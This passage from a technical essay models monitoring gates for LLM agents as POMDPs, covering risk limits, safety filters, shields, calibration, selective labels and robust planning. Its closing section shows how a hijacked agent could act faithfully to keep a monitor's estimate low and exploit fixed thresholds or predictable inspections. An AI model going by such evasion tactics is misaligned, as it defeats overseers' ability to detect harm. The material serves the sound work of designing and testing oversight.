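| 500, one time in 5 | 400 | 500 |
| 50,000, one time in 500 | 400 | 4,000 |

A limit of 200 on the worst 1% would allow the approval in the first row and forbid it in the other two. But this measure is the same for the second and third rows, because when damage is rarer than the chosen share, the measure equals the expected loss divided by that share. A company that fears a one-in-100,000 disaster therefore has to use a much smaller share, for which it has the least data.

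Applying the limit to a whole session is harder still, because whether one more loss would push the session into the worst 1% depends on how much the company has already lost. The gate in the example never observes those losses, so it would have to track a joint distribution over the hidden state and the loss so far, instead of p alone.

### Forbidding actions that leave no way back

The fourth remedy, a safety filter, comes from control engineering. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable, which is different from predicting whether the action itself does damage. Suppose a shopping agent can remove at most five items from a cart before checkout and must get the total down to $50. The cart holds seven items at $20 and one at $5. Removing five of the $20 items leaves $45. Removing the $5 item first lowers the total and breaks no rule, but the agent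 can then get no lower than $60, so the filter would replace that action.

Pandya and colleagues build such a filter for language-model agents. Their POMDP replaces the reward with a failure margin ℓ(s). The margin measures how far the state s is from failure, for instance the budget minus the cart's total, and is negative once failure has occurred. The value function is the best worst margin that any policy can achieve:

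V = max over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ(sₜ)

Ordinary rewards are summed, so a thousand useful emails can compensate for one disaster. Taking a minimum instead prevents this. If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure.

The value also satisfies a version of the Bellman equation. With z for the agent's internal summary of its recent observations and actions,

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] } and V(z) = maxₐ Q(z, a)

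The filter lets the agent's action go ahead if its Q is positive and otherwise substitutes the action with the highest Q.

The expectation in this formula weakens the guarantee. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the action passes, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of making failure unavoidable. Pandya and colleagues also assume that each summary corresponds to a single state of the world. They note that a stricter version would require every state consistent with the summary to be safe. At the invented gate, that version would allow only refusal, because p is never zero and both other actions can do damage in a harmful session.

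### Training the monitor and the fallback together

Nobody can calculate these values exactly for an agent that reads and writes text, so to build ReGuard, Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters to estimate Q. The model learned by trial and error in a simulator that reported the true margin after each step. The sign of the estimate serves as the monitor, and the action with the highest estimate serves as the fallback. Because both come from the same estimate, the monitor should raise an alarm while the fallback still has time to work.

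The main test was a simulated car that moves at constant speed past two obstacles. At each step, ReGuard read a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. Driving by itself, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller trained in the same way but with full access to the state succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. The best of five general-purpose language models, GPT-5 with minimal thinking, succeeded in 39.5%, though all five models are now old.

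ReGuard's monitor was less reliable than its driving. The monitor recognised 99% of the proposed actions from which the fallback could recover, but it wrongly allowed 44% of those from which the fallback couldn't, because it overestimated the fallback's ability to recover.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on three other agents and compared it with a guardrail that could only stop the car. The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened. It didn't raise the share of runs that reached the goal, whereas ReGuard achieved the highest share with all three agents. Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only guardrail helped little. Its monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so its alarms came too late for the car to recover.

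The second test used a shopping site with a $50 budget and a limit of five removals, as in the example above. ReGuard kept the final total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, the same number as GPT-4o. Pandya and colleagues had trained ReGuard from a model that stayed within budget for five. A difference of two carts out of eight is weak evidence.

In the third test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Advice at the steps where the monitor detected danger raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver was told to follow only advice that seemed urgent, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this test measured how well it persuaded the driver, not whether it could work out the correct action. The test is still relevant to a gate that asks people for confirmation, because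 a correct warning doesn't prevent harm if the person ignores it.

ReGuard has no formal guarantee of safety, and training it requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many kinds of agent have no such simulator. The letter-answering company would need simulated customers, attackers and office systems, along with a number for how far an email is from breaching someone's privacy, which is much harder to define than a car's distance from an obstacle.

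### Screening each action by its risk

A designer who can't compute the whole safe set can limit the risk of each action as it comes up. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, do this without keeping a belief. Their controller uses a short window of recent observations and actions to score each possible action from 0 to 1 for the risk of a safety violation in the near future. It discards the actions whose risk exceeds a limit and picks the one with the highest estimated value from the rest. Several networks estimate this value, and the controller becomes more cautious as the risk rises by moving from the highest estimate towards the lowest. If no action passes the limit, the controller takes the one with the least risk.

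Liu and colleagues tested the controller on insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients, ten adults and ten adolescents, with a risk limit of 0.25.

| | Time in healthy range | Time with low blood sugar | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, risk limit | 82.0% | 4.2% | 144 s |
| Adults, POMDP planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 1,351 s |
| Adolescents, risk limit | 71.6% | 11.2% | 136 s |
| Adolescents, POMDP planner | 56.9% | 10.0% | 1,346 s |

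The large saving in time is the clearest result. The advantage in safety is less certain, because patients varied widely and a conventional controller without learning kept adults' blood sugar in range 80.4% of the time. With two other learning methods designed for safety, adults had low blood sugar only 1.9% of the time, but high blood sugar was more common.

In a simulated navigation task, the controller had an average safety cost of 37, compared with 110 for a standard learning method, but its reward was also lower, at 5.4 compared with 11.4. A safety cost of 37 shows that the limit isn't absolute. It applies to a learned estimate, and the controller still has to act when every option exceeds it. In the insulin test, Liu and colleagues found that the estimated and realised risks were on the same side of the limit in 98% of steps. But they calculated the realised risk with the controller's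 own formula, so the comparison doesn't test whether the formula measures the right danger.

Mazzi and colleagues keep the belief and add a shield to POMCP, the tree search described earlier. They define the risk of an action as the probability that it leads from the current belief to an unwanted state. One of their robots can drive at three speeds along a path whose segments are clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. At full speed the probability of a collision in these conditions is 2.8%, 11% and 25%, so the risk is

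0.028p₀ + 0.11p₁ + 0.25p₂

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the robot's beliefs in the three conditions.

The shield is built and used as follows.

1. An expert writes a rule with blanks, such as "drive fast only if p₀ is at least x₁ or p₂ is at most x₂", and a limit on risk, here 5%.
2. A program fills in the blanks to match as many of the planner's past decisions as possible while respecting the limit.
3. Before each search, the shield removes the actions that the rule forbids at the current belief.
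4. If none remain, the robot takes a safe action that the expert has named in advance.

Mazzi and colleagues gave the planner bad settings to see whether the shield would compensate. In the tiger problem, the worst setting produced an average return of −4.17, and the shield raised it to 3.70, the same as for the best policy. For a robot managing its battery, the shield raised the return from 30.3 to 42.5 under the worst setting. With correct settings the gains were small, though in the speed problem seven interventions in 3,500 steps raised the average return from 24.7 to 26.0.

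The speed rule doesn't enforce its 5% limit. The program set x₁ to 0.910 and x₂ to 0.011, and Mazzi and colleagues calculate a worst-case risk of 3.3% by assuming both conditions hold, but the rule requires only one. If the robot is almost sure that a segment is lightly obstructed, p₂ is below 0.011 and the rule allows full speed at a risk of about 11%. The shield also allows beliefs that fall slightly outside the rule. Applying the risk formula directly to the current belief would avoid both problems, though an expert would still have to define the unwanted states and supply the probabilities.

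### Worst-case beliefs

All these limits depend on the belief, which is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) considers systems in which some events have no known probability. In its example, a landing aircraft tracks a maintenance vehicle that may or may not cross the runway. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with the readings, over every way the vehicle might behave.

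For the invented gate, suppose the company knows only that a benign session turns harmful with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05 per step. If the gate approves at p = 0.02 and the next reading is a flag, p is between 0.20 and 0.37. Under the one-step rule, the gate mitigates if it uses the lower figure and refuses if it cautiously uses the higher one. With two states, the highest probability of turning harmful always gives the highest p, so the gate needs to track p only for the two extremes of that probability.

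With more states there may be no single worst case, because an assumption that implies less risk than others now can imply the most after the next reading. The monitor must then track a set of beliefs. Junges and colleagues construct a system with 2n + 1 states that requires 2ⁿ beliefs, so 41 states can require about a million. The monitor also can't simply drop small probabilities, because a later reading may be possible only in the state it dropped, and the error in the estimated risk then has no upper bound.

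An alternative is to write out all the paths the system could have taken, step by step, and restart any path that contradicts a reading. A standard program then finds the behaviour with the greatest risk. The running time grows only polynomially, but memory use grows with the length of the session.

Junges and colleagues tested both methods on 50 simulated runs of each problem, allowing one second per update. On two versions of the airport problem with a more complex sensor, tracking beliefs failed in every run. The alternative completed all 50 runs of 500 readings in both versions when it used its faster solver, but its exact solver completed only 11 runs of the larger version. Tracking beliefs was more reliable in a task where a robot had to avoid another robot. A worst-case estimate is therefore practical for some systems of moderate size, but it can make a gate much stricter because it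 assumes every unknown will turn out badly.

### When refusal is the safe default

Liu's controller and Mazzi's shield both need a fallback action, and many guardrails use refusal. Refusal is a safe fallback if the failure margin would stay positive with the gate refusing everything from now on. If the margin would eventually become negative, refusal only postpones the failure or even causes it.

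Refusal fails this test in most of the simulations above. The car keeps moving, the patient's blood sugar rises without insulin, and the shopping cart is still over budget at checkout. Refusal can also fail in an office, as when a customer writes to stop a payment scheduled for midnight and refusing the agent's request to the bank lets the payment go through.

For most emails, however, refusal is acceptable because an unsent reply usually does little damage overnight. The invented example also assumes that refusing a hijacked agent loses nothing. In these cases, refusal has advantages over a learned recovery. It needs no simulator, and it can't fail as ReGuard did when it overestimated its ability to recover. A recovery action also has effects of its own, so a gate that misjudges the situation can do damage by taking one.

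Refusal can also become unsafe partway through a task, as with the half-finished database migration earlier. The gate should therefore apply its strictest limit to the step that begins such a task and have a tested way to finish or undo the task if p rises later.

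## Estimating the probabilities and testing the policy

Every belief, threshold and limit at the gate depends on estimated probabilities, and a wrong estimate can change a decision even if the update and the planning are correct. Suppose the gate's belief equals the starting probability, it approves an email, and the monitor flags the next one. If the starting probability and the probability of turning harmful at each step are both 0.02, p rises to 0.248 and the one-step rule mitigates. If both are 0.002, the same flag leaves p at 0.031 and the rule approves.

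| True value of both probabilities | p after the flag | Expected reward for approving | Expected reward for mitigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.031 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.248 | −17.3 | −0.4 |

If the company assumes 0.002 and the truth is 0.02, the gate loses about 17 on this email. The opposite mistake loses 1.4.

### Where each number comes from

The starting probability is hard to estimate because harm is rare. If the company audits 300 sessions and finds no harm, it can rule out a rate of 2%, but a rate of 1% would still produce no harm in the sample 5% of the time. Working backwards from the share of flagged emails takes less work but is riskier. Suppose the true starting probability is 0.002 and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 11%, but the company believes it is 10%. The monitor then flags 11.1% of first emails, and the company would infer a starting probability of 0.016,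 which is eight times the true value.

To estimate the probability that a benign agent turns harmful at a given step, an auditor has to find the step at which the agent went wrong. The auditor should divide the number of times agents turned harmful by the number of benign steps, not by the number of sessions, because a session that the gate ended early might have turned harmful later. The auditor should keep both counts separately for each action.

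The monitor's false-alarm rate is the easiest number to estimate, since nearly all traffic is benign. The hit rate is usually estimated from staged attacks. If the monitor flags 40 of 50 staged attacks, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. Over that interval, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by between 6.7 and 8.9, while a quiet reading divides them by between 2.7 and 8. The company therefore knows much less about how far to lower the odds after a quiet reading than about how far to raise them after a flag. Real attacks may also be harder to spot than staged ones.

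The effect of mitigation is easy to overestimate. When the gate mitigates at p = 0.248, 86% of the sessions are benign at the next step, but most were benign already, and 74% would be benign even if mitigation never brought a hijacked agent back to its task. To measure the effect, the company could stage hijackings in a test system and send the reminder in a random half of them. The result would affect the policy, because the threshold for refusing with two decisions left would fall from 0.184 to 0.138 if mitigation never brought an agent back to its task.

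### Learning from sessions that nobody has audited

For most sessions, the company has only the monitor's readings and the gate's actions. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the probabilities from such records.

1. Start with a guess for every probability.
2. For each step of each session, use the current estimates to compute the probability that the session was harmful, given all of its readings, including later ones.
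3. Treat these probabilities as fractional counts and compute new estimates from them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The new estimate of the probability of turning harmful after an approval, for example, is

Σ P(benign at t, harmful at t + 1 | all readings) / Σ P(benign at t | all readings)

where both sums cover every step t at which the gate approved and another reading followed.

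Suppose a session in the invented example has a quiet reading, an approval and then a flag. The probability is 0.03 that it was harmful from the start, 0.14 that it turned harmful between the readings, and 0.83 that it stayed benign. The session therefore adds 0.14 to the top sum and 0.97 to the bottom one. Its flag counts as 0.17 of a hit and 0.83 of a false alarm.

Each round of expectation-maximization (EM) produces estimates that make the recorded readings at least as probable as the previous estimates did. But EM can settle on estimates that are better than nearby ones without being the best overall, so analysts usually run it from several starting points.

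### When different models fit the same data

EM returns estimates even when the data can't determine the probabilities. Suppose the company keeps only the first reading of each session, and 11.4% of these are flags. The example's settings would produce this figure, but so would a starting probability of 14% with a hit rate of 20%, or a monitor with an 11.4% false-alarm rate and no harmful sessions.

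Longer records help because harm persists from step to step. If the gate approves throughout, about 126 sessions in 10,000 begin with three flags. If flags were just as common at each step but independent, only about 21 would. This excess is evidence of a lasting hidden state.

The company can work out how many readings it needs by counting the unknowns. The example has four under approval: the starting probability, the probability of turning harmful, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Two readings have four possible outcomes and so give only three independent frequencies, which is too few to determine four unknowns, while three readings give seven. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that three consecutive readings are enough under fairly general conditions, and *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov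 models* (2015) adds that one reading is never enough. With more hidden states, a monitor that only flags or stays quiet needs longer records. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that 2r − 1 consecutive readings are enough for r hidden states, except for some special parameter values, so seven readings would be enough for four states.

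These theorems assume that the hidden process is in its long-run steady state, which short sessions don't reach. Their central argument still works for the invented gate, because the three readings are independent once the middle state is known. But the theorems apply only to unlimited data. According to *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters* (2021), estimation from a finite record becomes difficult as successive states approach independence, as they would if a company's agents recovered from hijacking almost immediately.

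The readings also can't show which hidden state is the harmful one. The theorems guarantee recovery of the parameters only up to a swap of the labels, and the two states may not correspond to benign and harmful at all. If the monitor often flags honest emails about fraud complaints, EM may separate sessions about fraud from the rest. Someone has to audit a few sessions from each group to find out what each group represents.

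### What a refusal hides

The company often learns about harm only from emails that it sent, which the gate had already approved. In the example, 2% of all first emails come from harmful sessions, but only 0.45% of the unflagged ones that the gate approves do. Estimating the starting probability from the approved emails would make the gate more lenient. If the company started from 0.45%, a flag on the first email would raise p to 0.035 instead of 0.14, and the one-step rule would approve the email. The company also can't estimate the hit rate from the approved first emails, since the monitor flagged none of them.

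Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), which adapts EM to such data, lists examples from medical testing, hiring, credit and content moderation. The main example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) is bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody sees what that person would have done if released, and nobody can infer it from the data without further assumptions.

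The problem is worse when testing a lenient rule than a strict one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls helping a small lender test an automated system on past loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the system would have rejected a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that the officer had rejected and the system would have approved. According to D'Amour, past data can then only bound the new system's performance, and the gap between the bounds is proportional to the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept.

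Suppose that, out of every 100 emails, a new gate would approve four that the old gate refused. Those four would earn 40 if all came from benign sessions and −400 if all came from harmful ones. This range is wide compared with the 1,000 that 100 ordinary emails earn.

The gate has one advantage over the lender, because an investigator can often work out from the log whether the session was harmful when the gate refused. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never come about. Whether the session was harmful is a hidden outcome, while the damage a refused email would have done never comes about.

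### Audits, sandboxes and exploration

The easiest remedy is to fill in the missing outcomes. Lenders call this "reject inference", and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions, some of which extrapolate from accepted applicants to rejected ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that assumes a bad outcome when several decision makers consistently reject a case. At a gate, that assumption would make a false alarm shared by all the monitors look like proof of harm. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes a more careful approach to predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for cases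 whose outcomes are certain and evaluates the uncertain ones separately, against experts' guesses.

Investigators can collect new evidence by auditing emails at random. Of 10,000 first emails in the example, the monitor flags 1,140, of which 160 come from harmful sessions, and misses another 40 harmful sessions among the 8,860 emails it doesn't flag. If investigators audit 500 emails from each group, they can expect to find about 70 harmful sessions among the flagged emails and two among the unflagged ones. Each harmful session found in the unflagged sample represents about 18 among all the unflagged emails. The estimated hit rate, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, is therefore about 90% if investigators find one in that sample, 82% if they find two and 69% if they find four. Measuring misses accurately takes thousands of audits, and the auditors make mistakes too.

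Running refused actions in a sandbox can also supply some of the missing outcomes without real harm, but keeping the sandbox realistic takes engineering work.

Exploration means letting through a small random share of the actions that the gate would normally refuse. If the gate explores one refusal in 100, each outcome it observes this way represents 100 refusals. But at p = 0.60, an exploratory approval loses about 55 more in immediate reward than a refusal, so 100 of them lose as much as 550 ordinary emails earn. Mitigating instead loses only about 9 more than a refusal, but it shows only what happens after a mitigation. A company shouldn't explore with actions whose worst outcome it couldn't survive.

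Existing differences between decision makers can provide some of the same evidence. If a company randomly assigns sessions to a strict or a lenient reviewer, the lenient reviewer's approvals show what would have happened if the strict reviewer had approved some of what they refused. D'Amour reports that combining data from both sides of such a trial narrows the bounds on a new automated system. This method treats cases as unconnected, but a decision at a gate affects the rest of the session, so the trial should assign whole sessions rather than single emails.

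### Planning for the worst model

A company that can't pin the probabilities down can plan for a whole set of models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes such a set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given, for instance, the historical data. A robust POMDP extends the idea to hidden states. Its best policy solves

max over policies π of the minimum over models M in the set of V(π, M)

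where V(π, M) is the expected total reward of policy π if M is the true model. If the set contains the true model, this minimum is a guaranteed lower bound on performance.

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives each uncertain probability a range and alternates between two steps. The first computes a policy with limited memory for one model whose probabilities fall within those ranges. The second finds the model within the ranges where that policy performs worst, which is then used to compute the next policy. A neural network generates the policies, so a new one may be worse than the last, but the method computes each policy's worst-case performance exactly and keeps the policy for which it is best. In four test problems, the method was more robust than several simpler methods and competitive with a leading solver.

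Setting a separate range for each probability can admit models that nobody believes in. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) uses shared variables instead, so a modeller can specify that one unknown affects several probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a survey, reports that when the state is hidden, the answer can also depend on whether the worst case is fixed for the whole session or can change at every step.

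A robust policy, like a worst-case belief, can be needlessly cautious. Suppose the company knows only that both harm probabilities in the opening example are between 0.002 and 0.02. After the flag, the lowest expected immediate reward is −17.3 for approving, −0.4 for mitigating and −1.9 for refusing, so under a robust one-step rule the company mitigates. If 0.002 is correct, mitigating earns 1.4 less than approving on every flagged email. The company would mitigate under this rule however unlikely 0.02 is, but if it were still 95% sure of 0.002 after seeing the flag, it would do better on average by approving.

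*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that a robust policy can't beat the ordinary best policy if the ordinary model is right. The loss is sometimes small, however. In the small control problems of *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), robust policies greatly reduced worst-case costs and raised ordinary costs only slightly. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that several policies can be equally good in the worst case but differ in ordinary conditions, and proposes a way to choose the best of them.

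### How much error a finished policy can tolerate

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the observation probabilities can shift before a finished policy loses too much value. The method finds the worst case for a shift of a given size, then searches for the largest shift that keeps the loss within the limit.

The amount of error in the probabilities that a policy can tolerate varies greatly between problems. In the tiger problem, a shift of 0.0031, which makes listening correct 84.7% of the time instead of 85%, is enough to lose 5% of the value. In a standard problem about a robot that examines rocks, the probabilities can shift by 0.14 before the policy loses as much.

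In one of their case studies, a factory uses an inspection machine as a gate to accept or reject parts, half of which are faulty. One policy is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Each policy lets through about one in 100 faulty parts when used with its own machine, but the second tolerates much larger errors in its machine's stated accuracy. A policy designed for a weak monitor may therefore be safer than one that depends on its monitor remaining highly accurate.

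By the same measure, the simple rule of refusing whenever the invented monitor raises a flag loses 5% of its value at a shift of about 0.027. The rule is more sensitive to false alarms than to misses because benign sessions are far more common. The loss would reach 5% if the hit rate alone fell from 80% to about 69%, or if the false-alarm rate alone rose from 10% to 13.5%.

### Finding the part that failed

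A gate can perform badly even if most of its parts work. Dixon's validation framework separates the possible errors, and each has an equivalent at the gate.

| Error | Example at the gate | Check |
|---|---|---|
| State | "Harmful" covers both hijacked and mistaken agents | See whether both respond alike to a reminder |
| Filter | p is 0.25 in sessions of which one in ten is harmful | Compare beliefs with audits |
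| Forecast | The model predicts that half of hijacked agents recover, but only a fifth do | Follow sessions after mitigation |
| Policy | The gate mitigates where refusing would earn more | Compare policies in simulation |
| Reward | The stated loss from a privacy breach is far too low | Ask managers whether they accept the decisions it implies |

Dixon treats wrongly chosen parameters as a further source of error. He tested the framework on one case, an agent that managed nine investments and made 18 monthly decisions. The case shows how to carry out the checks, but it is too small to show that they catch errors reliably.

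### Are all the parts there?

The first test is whether the system is a POMDP. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that collects rubbish in a café and has to judge from people's behaviour whether they want it to approach. It can approach, leave or keep probing. The paper lists what the system would need to count as a sound POMDP.

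| Part | What the robot's system does | What a POMDP needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observation model | Estimates intent from the video | The probability of the video given the intent |
| Belief | Judges each two-second clip afresh | An update that carries evidence forward |
| Transitions | Has no model of changing intent | Probabilities of change under each action |
| Policy | Prompts a language model to pick an action | Rewards and a computed best action |
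| Value of information | Analyses the video in detail when someone glances over or is close | A comparison of the expected benefit with the cost of the analysis |
| Calibration | Uses the model's estimates uncorrected | Probabilities that match actual frequencies |

The robot still chose a suitable action in about 74% of the clips in which someone had glanced at it, according to an expert who had also helped label the data. A system can therefore be useful without being a POMDP, but then its developers can't rely on theorems about POMDPs, and they have no explicit rewards or transition probabilities to check.

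### Is the belief calibrated?

Even a small audit can reveal a badly calibrated belief. After a flag on the first email, the gate calculates p = 0.14. An audit of 100 sessions flagged this way should find about 14 harmful ones if the starting probability is 0.02, but only one or two if it is 0.002.

Dixon measured the quality of beliefs with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. His agent divided its belief among five states of the economy. Since nobody can observe these states, he labeled each month based on the returns that followed.

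Dixon calls the agent's belief in an "inflation shock" almost perfectly calibrated, because it averaged 16.5% and the label applied in 16.7% of months. This match is weak evidence that the belief was accurate, since an agent that said 16.7% every month would have had a slightly better Brier score for that state, 0.139 compared with 0.142. Judged by these labels, the agent's beliefs over all five states were worse than an uninformed guess. Their Brier scores add up to 0.957, whereas assigning 20% to every state every month would have scored 0.80. Inaccurate labels may explain the poor scores, since the labels are based on returns, which are a poor guide to the state of the economy. Dixon treats the results as exploratory.

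### Does the policy beat simple rules?

Despite those beliefs, Dixon's agent had the best risk-adjusted return of the six strategies he compared, although dividing the money equally earned more. Removing the beliefs lowered its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 1.68 to 1.60. With so few decisions, this difference could easily be luck. Good results don't prove that the beliefs were right either, since an agent that overestimates the risk of a crisis may do well just by being cautious.

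For the invented gate, exact calculation gives the expected total reward of several simple rules, counted from the start of a session.

| Rule | Both harm probabilities 0.02 | Both harm probabilities 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | −438 | 115 |
| Mitigate everything | 101 | 118 |
| Mitigate if flagged, otherwise approve | 151 | 188 |
| Refuse if flagged, otherwise approve | 162 | 175 |

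The best policy for the 0.02 model, worth about 163 as calculated earlier, looks excellent only when compared with the weaker rules, so a fair test has to include the strongest rule.

Simulation shows only how the policy would perform if the model were right, so the company should also test the policy on logs that it didn't use for estimation. A log is a reliable test of the new policy only up to the first decision on which the old and new policies differ. If the old gate approved an email that the new one would have mitigated, the rest of the log shows how the agent behaved without the reminder.

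### Does it survive different parameters?

The table also shows why a company that is unsure of its numbers should test the policies with other plausible values before choosing one. Refusing on a flag is better than mitigating at 0.02 but worse at 0.002, because nearly all flags are then false alarms and ending the session throws away useful work.

Dixon varied three of his agent's settings one at a time and concluded that his results were robust. But when he reduced the weight on the belief-based forecasts from 0.65 to 0.40, the Sharpe ratio fell to 1.58, slightly below the 1.60 of the version without beliefs. He didn't vary the hidden states or the way the agent inferred them, the parts that had looked weakest in the calibration test.

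### Would anyone notice a change?

A policy that passes every test can fail later, when the agent, the monitor or the traffic changes. Dixon warns that an update to a language model can alter its beliefs even if the evidence stays the same.

The gate can detect some changes without audits, because its model predicts how often the monitor should raise a flag. The expected number of flags in 1,000 first emails is 114, give or take about ten. If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%, the expected number rises to about 163, an increase that is easy to detect.

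A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see. If the hit rate falls from 80% to 40%, the expected number of flags drops only from 114 to 106, well within ordinary variation. The company would need more than 10,000 first emails to detect the change reliably from flag counts, and by then the monitor would have missed over 100 harmful sessions. Rerunning 50 staged attacks after every update would reveal the drop at once, because the monitor would flag about 20 instead of 40.

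## When the monitored party adapts to the policy

A POMDP assumes that the transition and observation probabilities stay the same whatever policy the gate adopts. The gate's actions may change the session, as mitigation does, but the model assumes that nobody studies the thresholds and changes tactics in response. This assumption is reasonable for a worn machine part, but an attacker may well adapt to the policy.

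Suppose a hijacked agent in the invented example can work faithfully enough that the monitor flags it only 10% of the time, the same rate as an honest agent. An attacker who knows the policy has every hijacked agent do this until the twentieth email. After nineteen readings without a flag, the gate's estimate p that the twentieth email comes from a harmful session is 0.026. The true probability is 0.33, because those readings carried no information. If the monitor then misses the damaging email, the gate approves it. If the monitor flags it, p rises only to 0.17, so the gate mitigates when it should refuse.

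The transition probabilities can shift too. If a lenient gate makes hijacking profitable, more people will plant instructions, and the 0.02 chance of a session turning harmful will rise.

### Games in which one party sees the state

A partially observable stochastic game extends the POMDP to several decision makers, called players. The next state and the rewards depend on all the players' actions, and each player has its own observations. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

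In the one-sided form, only one player cannot fully observe the game. According to *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), the other player sees the whole course of the game and is unsure only of the action its opponent is about to take. Few attackers know that much, but Hammar still assumes they do in his thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, because a defender seldom knows what an attacker can see and should prepare for the worst.

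The defender still keeps a belief, but the prediction step now includes the attacker's strategy. If the attacker takes action c in state s with probability σ(c | b, s), the predicted belief is

m(s′) = Σₛ Σ_c b(s) σ(c | b, s) T(s, a, c, s′)

The defender therefore can't compute a belief without assuming something about how the attacker behaves. The correction step also needs such an assumption if the attacker's behaviour affects the readings. Suppose hijacked agents lie low nine times in ten. The monitor then flags 17% of their emails instead of 80%, and a flag raises p from 0.0396 to 0.07 instead of 0.248. But how often they should lie low depends on how the gate responds to flags, so each side's best strategy depends on the other's.

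The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Every finite one-sided zero-sum game with discounted rewards has one. Against any fixed attacker strategy, the defender's problem is an ordinary POMDP. Against any fixed defender strategy, the attacker's problem is an MDP, since the attacker sees the state and can calculate the defender's belief. Finding two strategies that are each best against the other is harder. For general partially observable stochastic games, the thesis cites a complexity class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. For one-sided games, an algorithm by Horák and colleagues keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief and tightens them by solving a series of single-step games.

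The informed player's advantage shrinks when its actions are visible. *The Stackelberg Equilibrium for One-sided Zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Zheng, Jung and Lin, 2021) studies a version in which the players take turns and see each other's moves. A move that uses private information also reveals some of it, which the opponent can exploit later. A hijacked agent has this problem at a gate that reads every proposal, because it must propose a damaging action before it can carry one out.

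### The inspection game

A much smaller game shows why the best policy may have to be random. An inspector decides whether to check a party that is tempted to break a rule. Suppose an unseen violation gains the party 1, a caught one loses it 9, and complying earns 0. If the inspector checks with probability q, a violation has an expected gain of

(1 − q) − 9q = 1 − 10q

At q = 0.1 the party is indifferent between violating and complying. At 0.11, violating loses 0.1 on average.

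A fixed schedule with the same number of checks does far worse. If the inspector checks exactly every tenth action and the party knows it, the party violates on the other nine and gains 9 per cycle. A fixed threshold has the same weakness, because a party that can work out its own p knows when the gate will approve. Randomness helps only because the party reacts to the policy. In an ordinary POMDP without a budget, choosing at random between two actions is never better than always taking the better one.

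Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, explains why no fixed pair of choices is stable. The inspector would rather not check a party that complies, but the party would rather violate if nobody checks. In equilibrium both act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. Each side's rate therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. If a check lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and a missed violation lowers it by 100 more than a caught one, the party violates 1% of the time. A heavier penalty for the party would reduce how often the inspector checks but not how often the party violates.

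An inspector who can commit to a random schedule in advance does better than one who cannot. In von Stengel's model, the monitored party then complies as long as any inspections remain. A company could announce that investigators will examine a random 11% of emails, and keep to that rate even after months without a violation.

Von Stengel also works out how to spread a few inspections over a longer time. With the payoffs above, if there are ten periods, one inspection and one intended violation, the inspector should use the inspection in each of the first nine periods with probability 1/19 and save it for the last with probability 10/19. The party can count the inspections, so it can violate safely once the inspection has been used. Its expected gain is 9/19, or about 0.47, so a single inspection doesn't deter it.

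The inspector can follow the best schedule without knowing how many violations went undetected, provided the penalty is always the same multiple of the gain. This suits a gate, which may never receive reports of the harm it missed.

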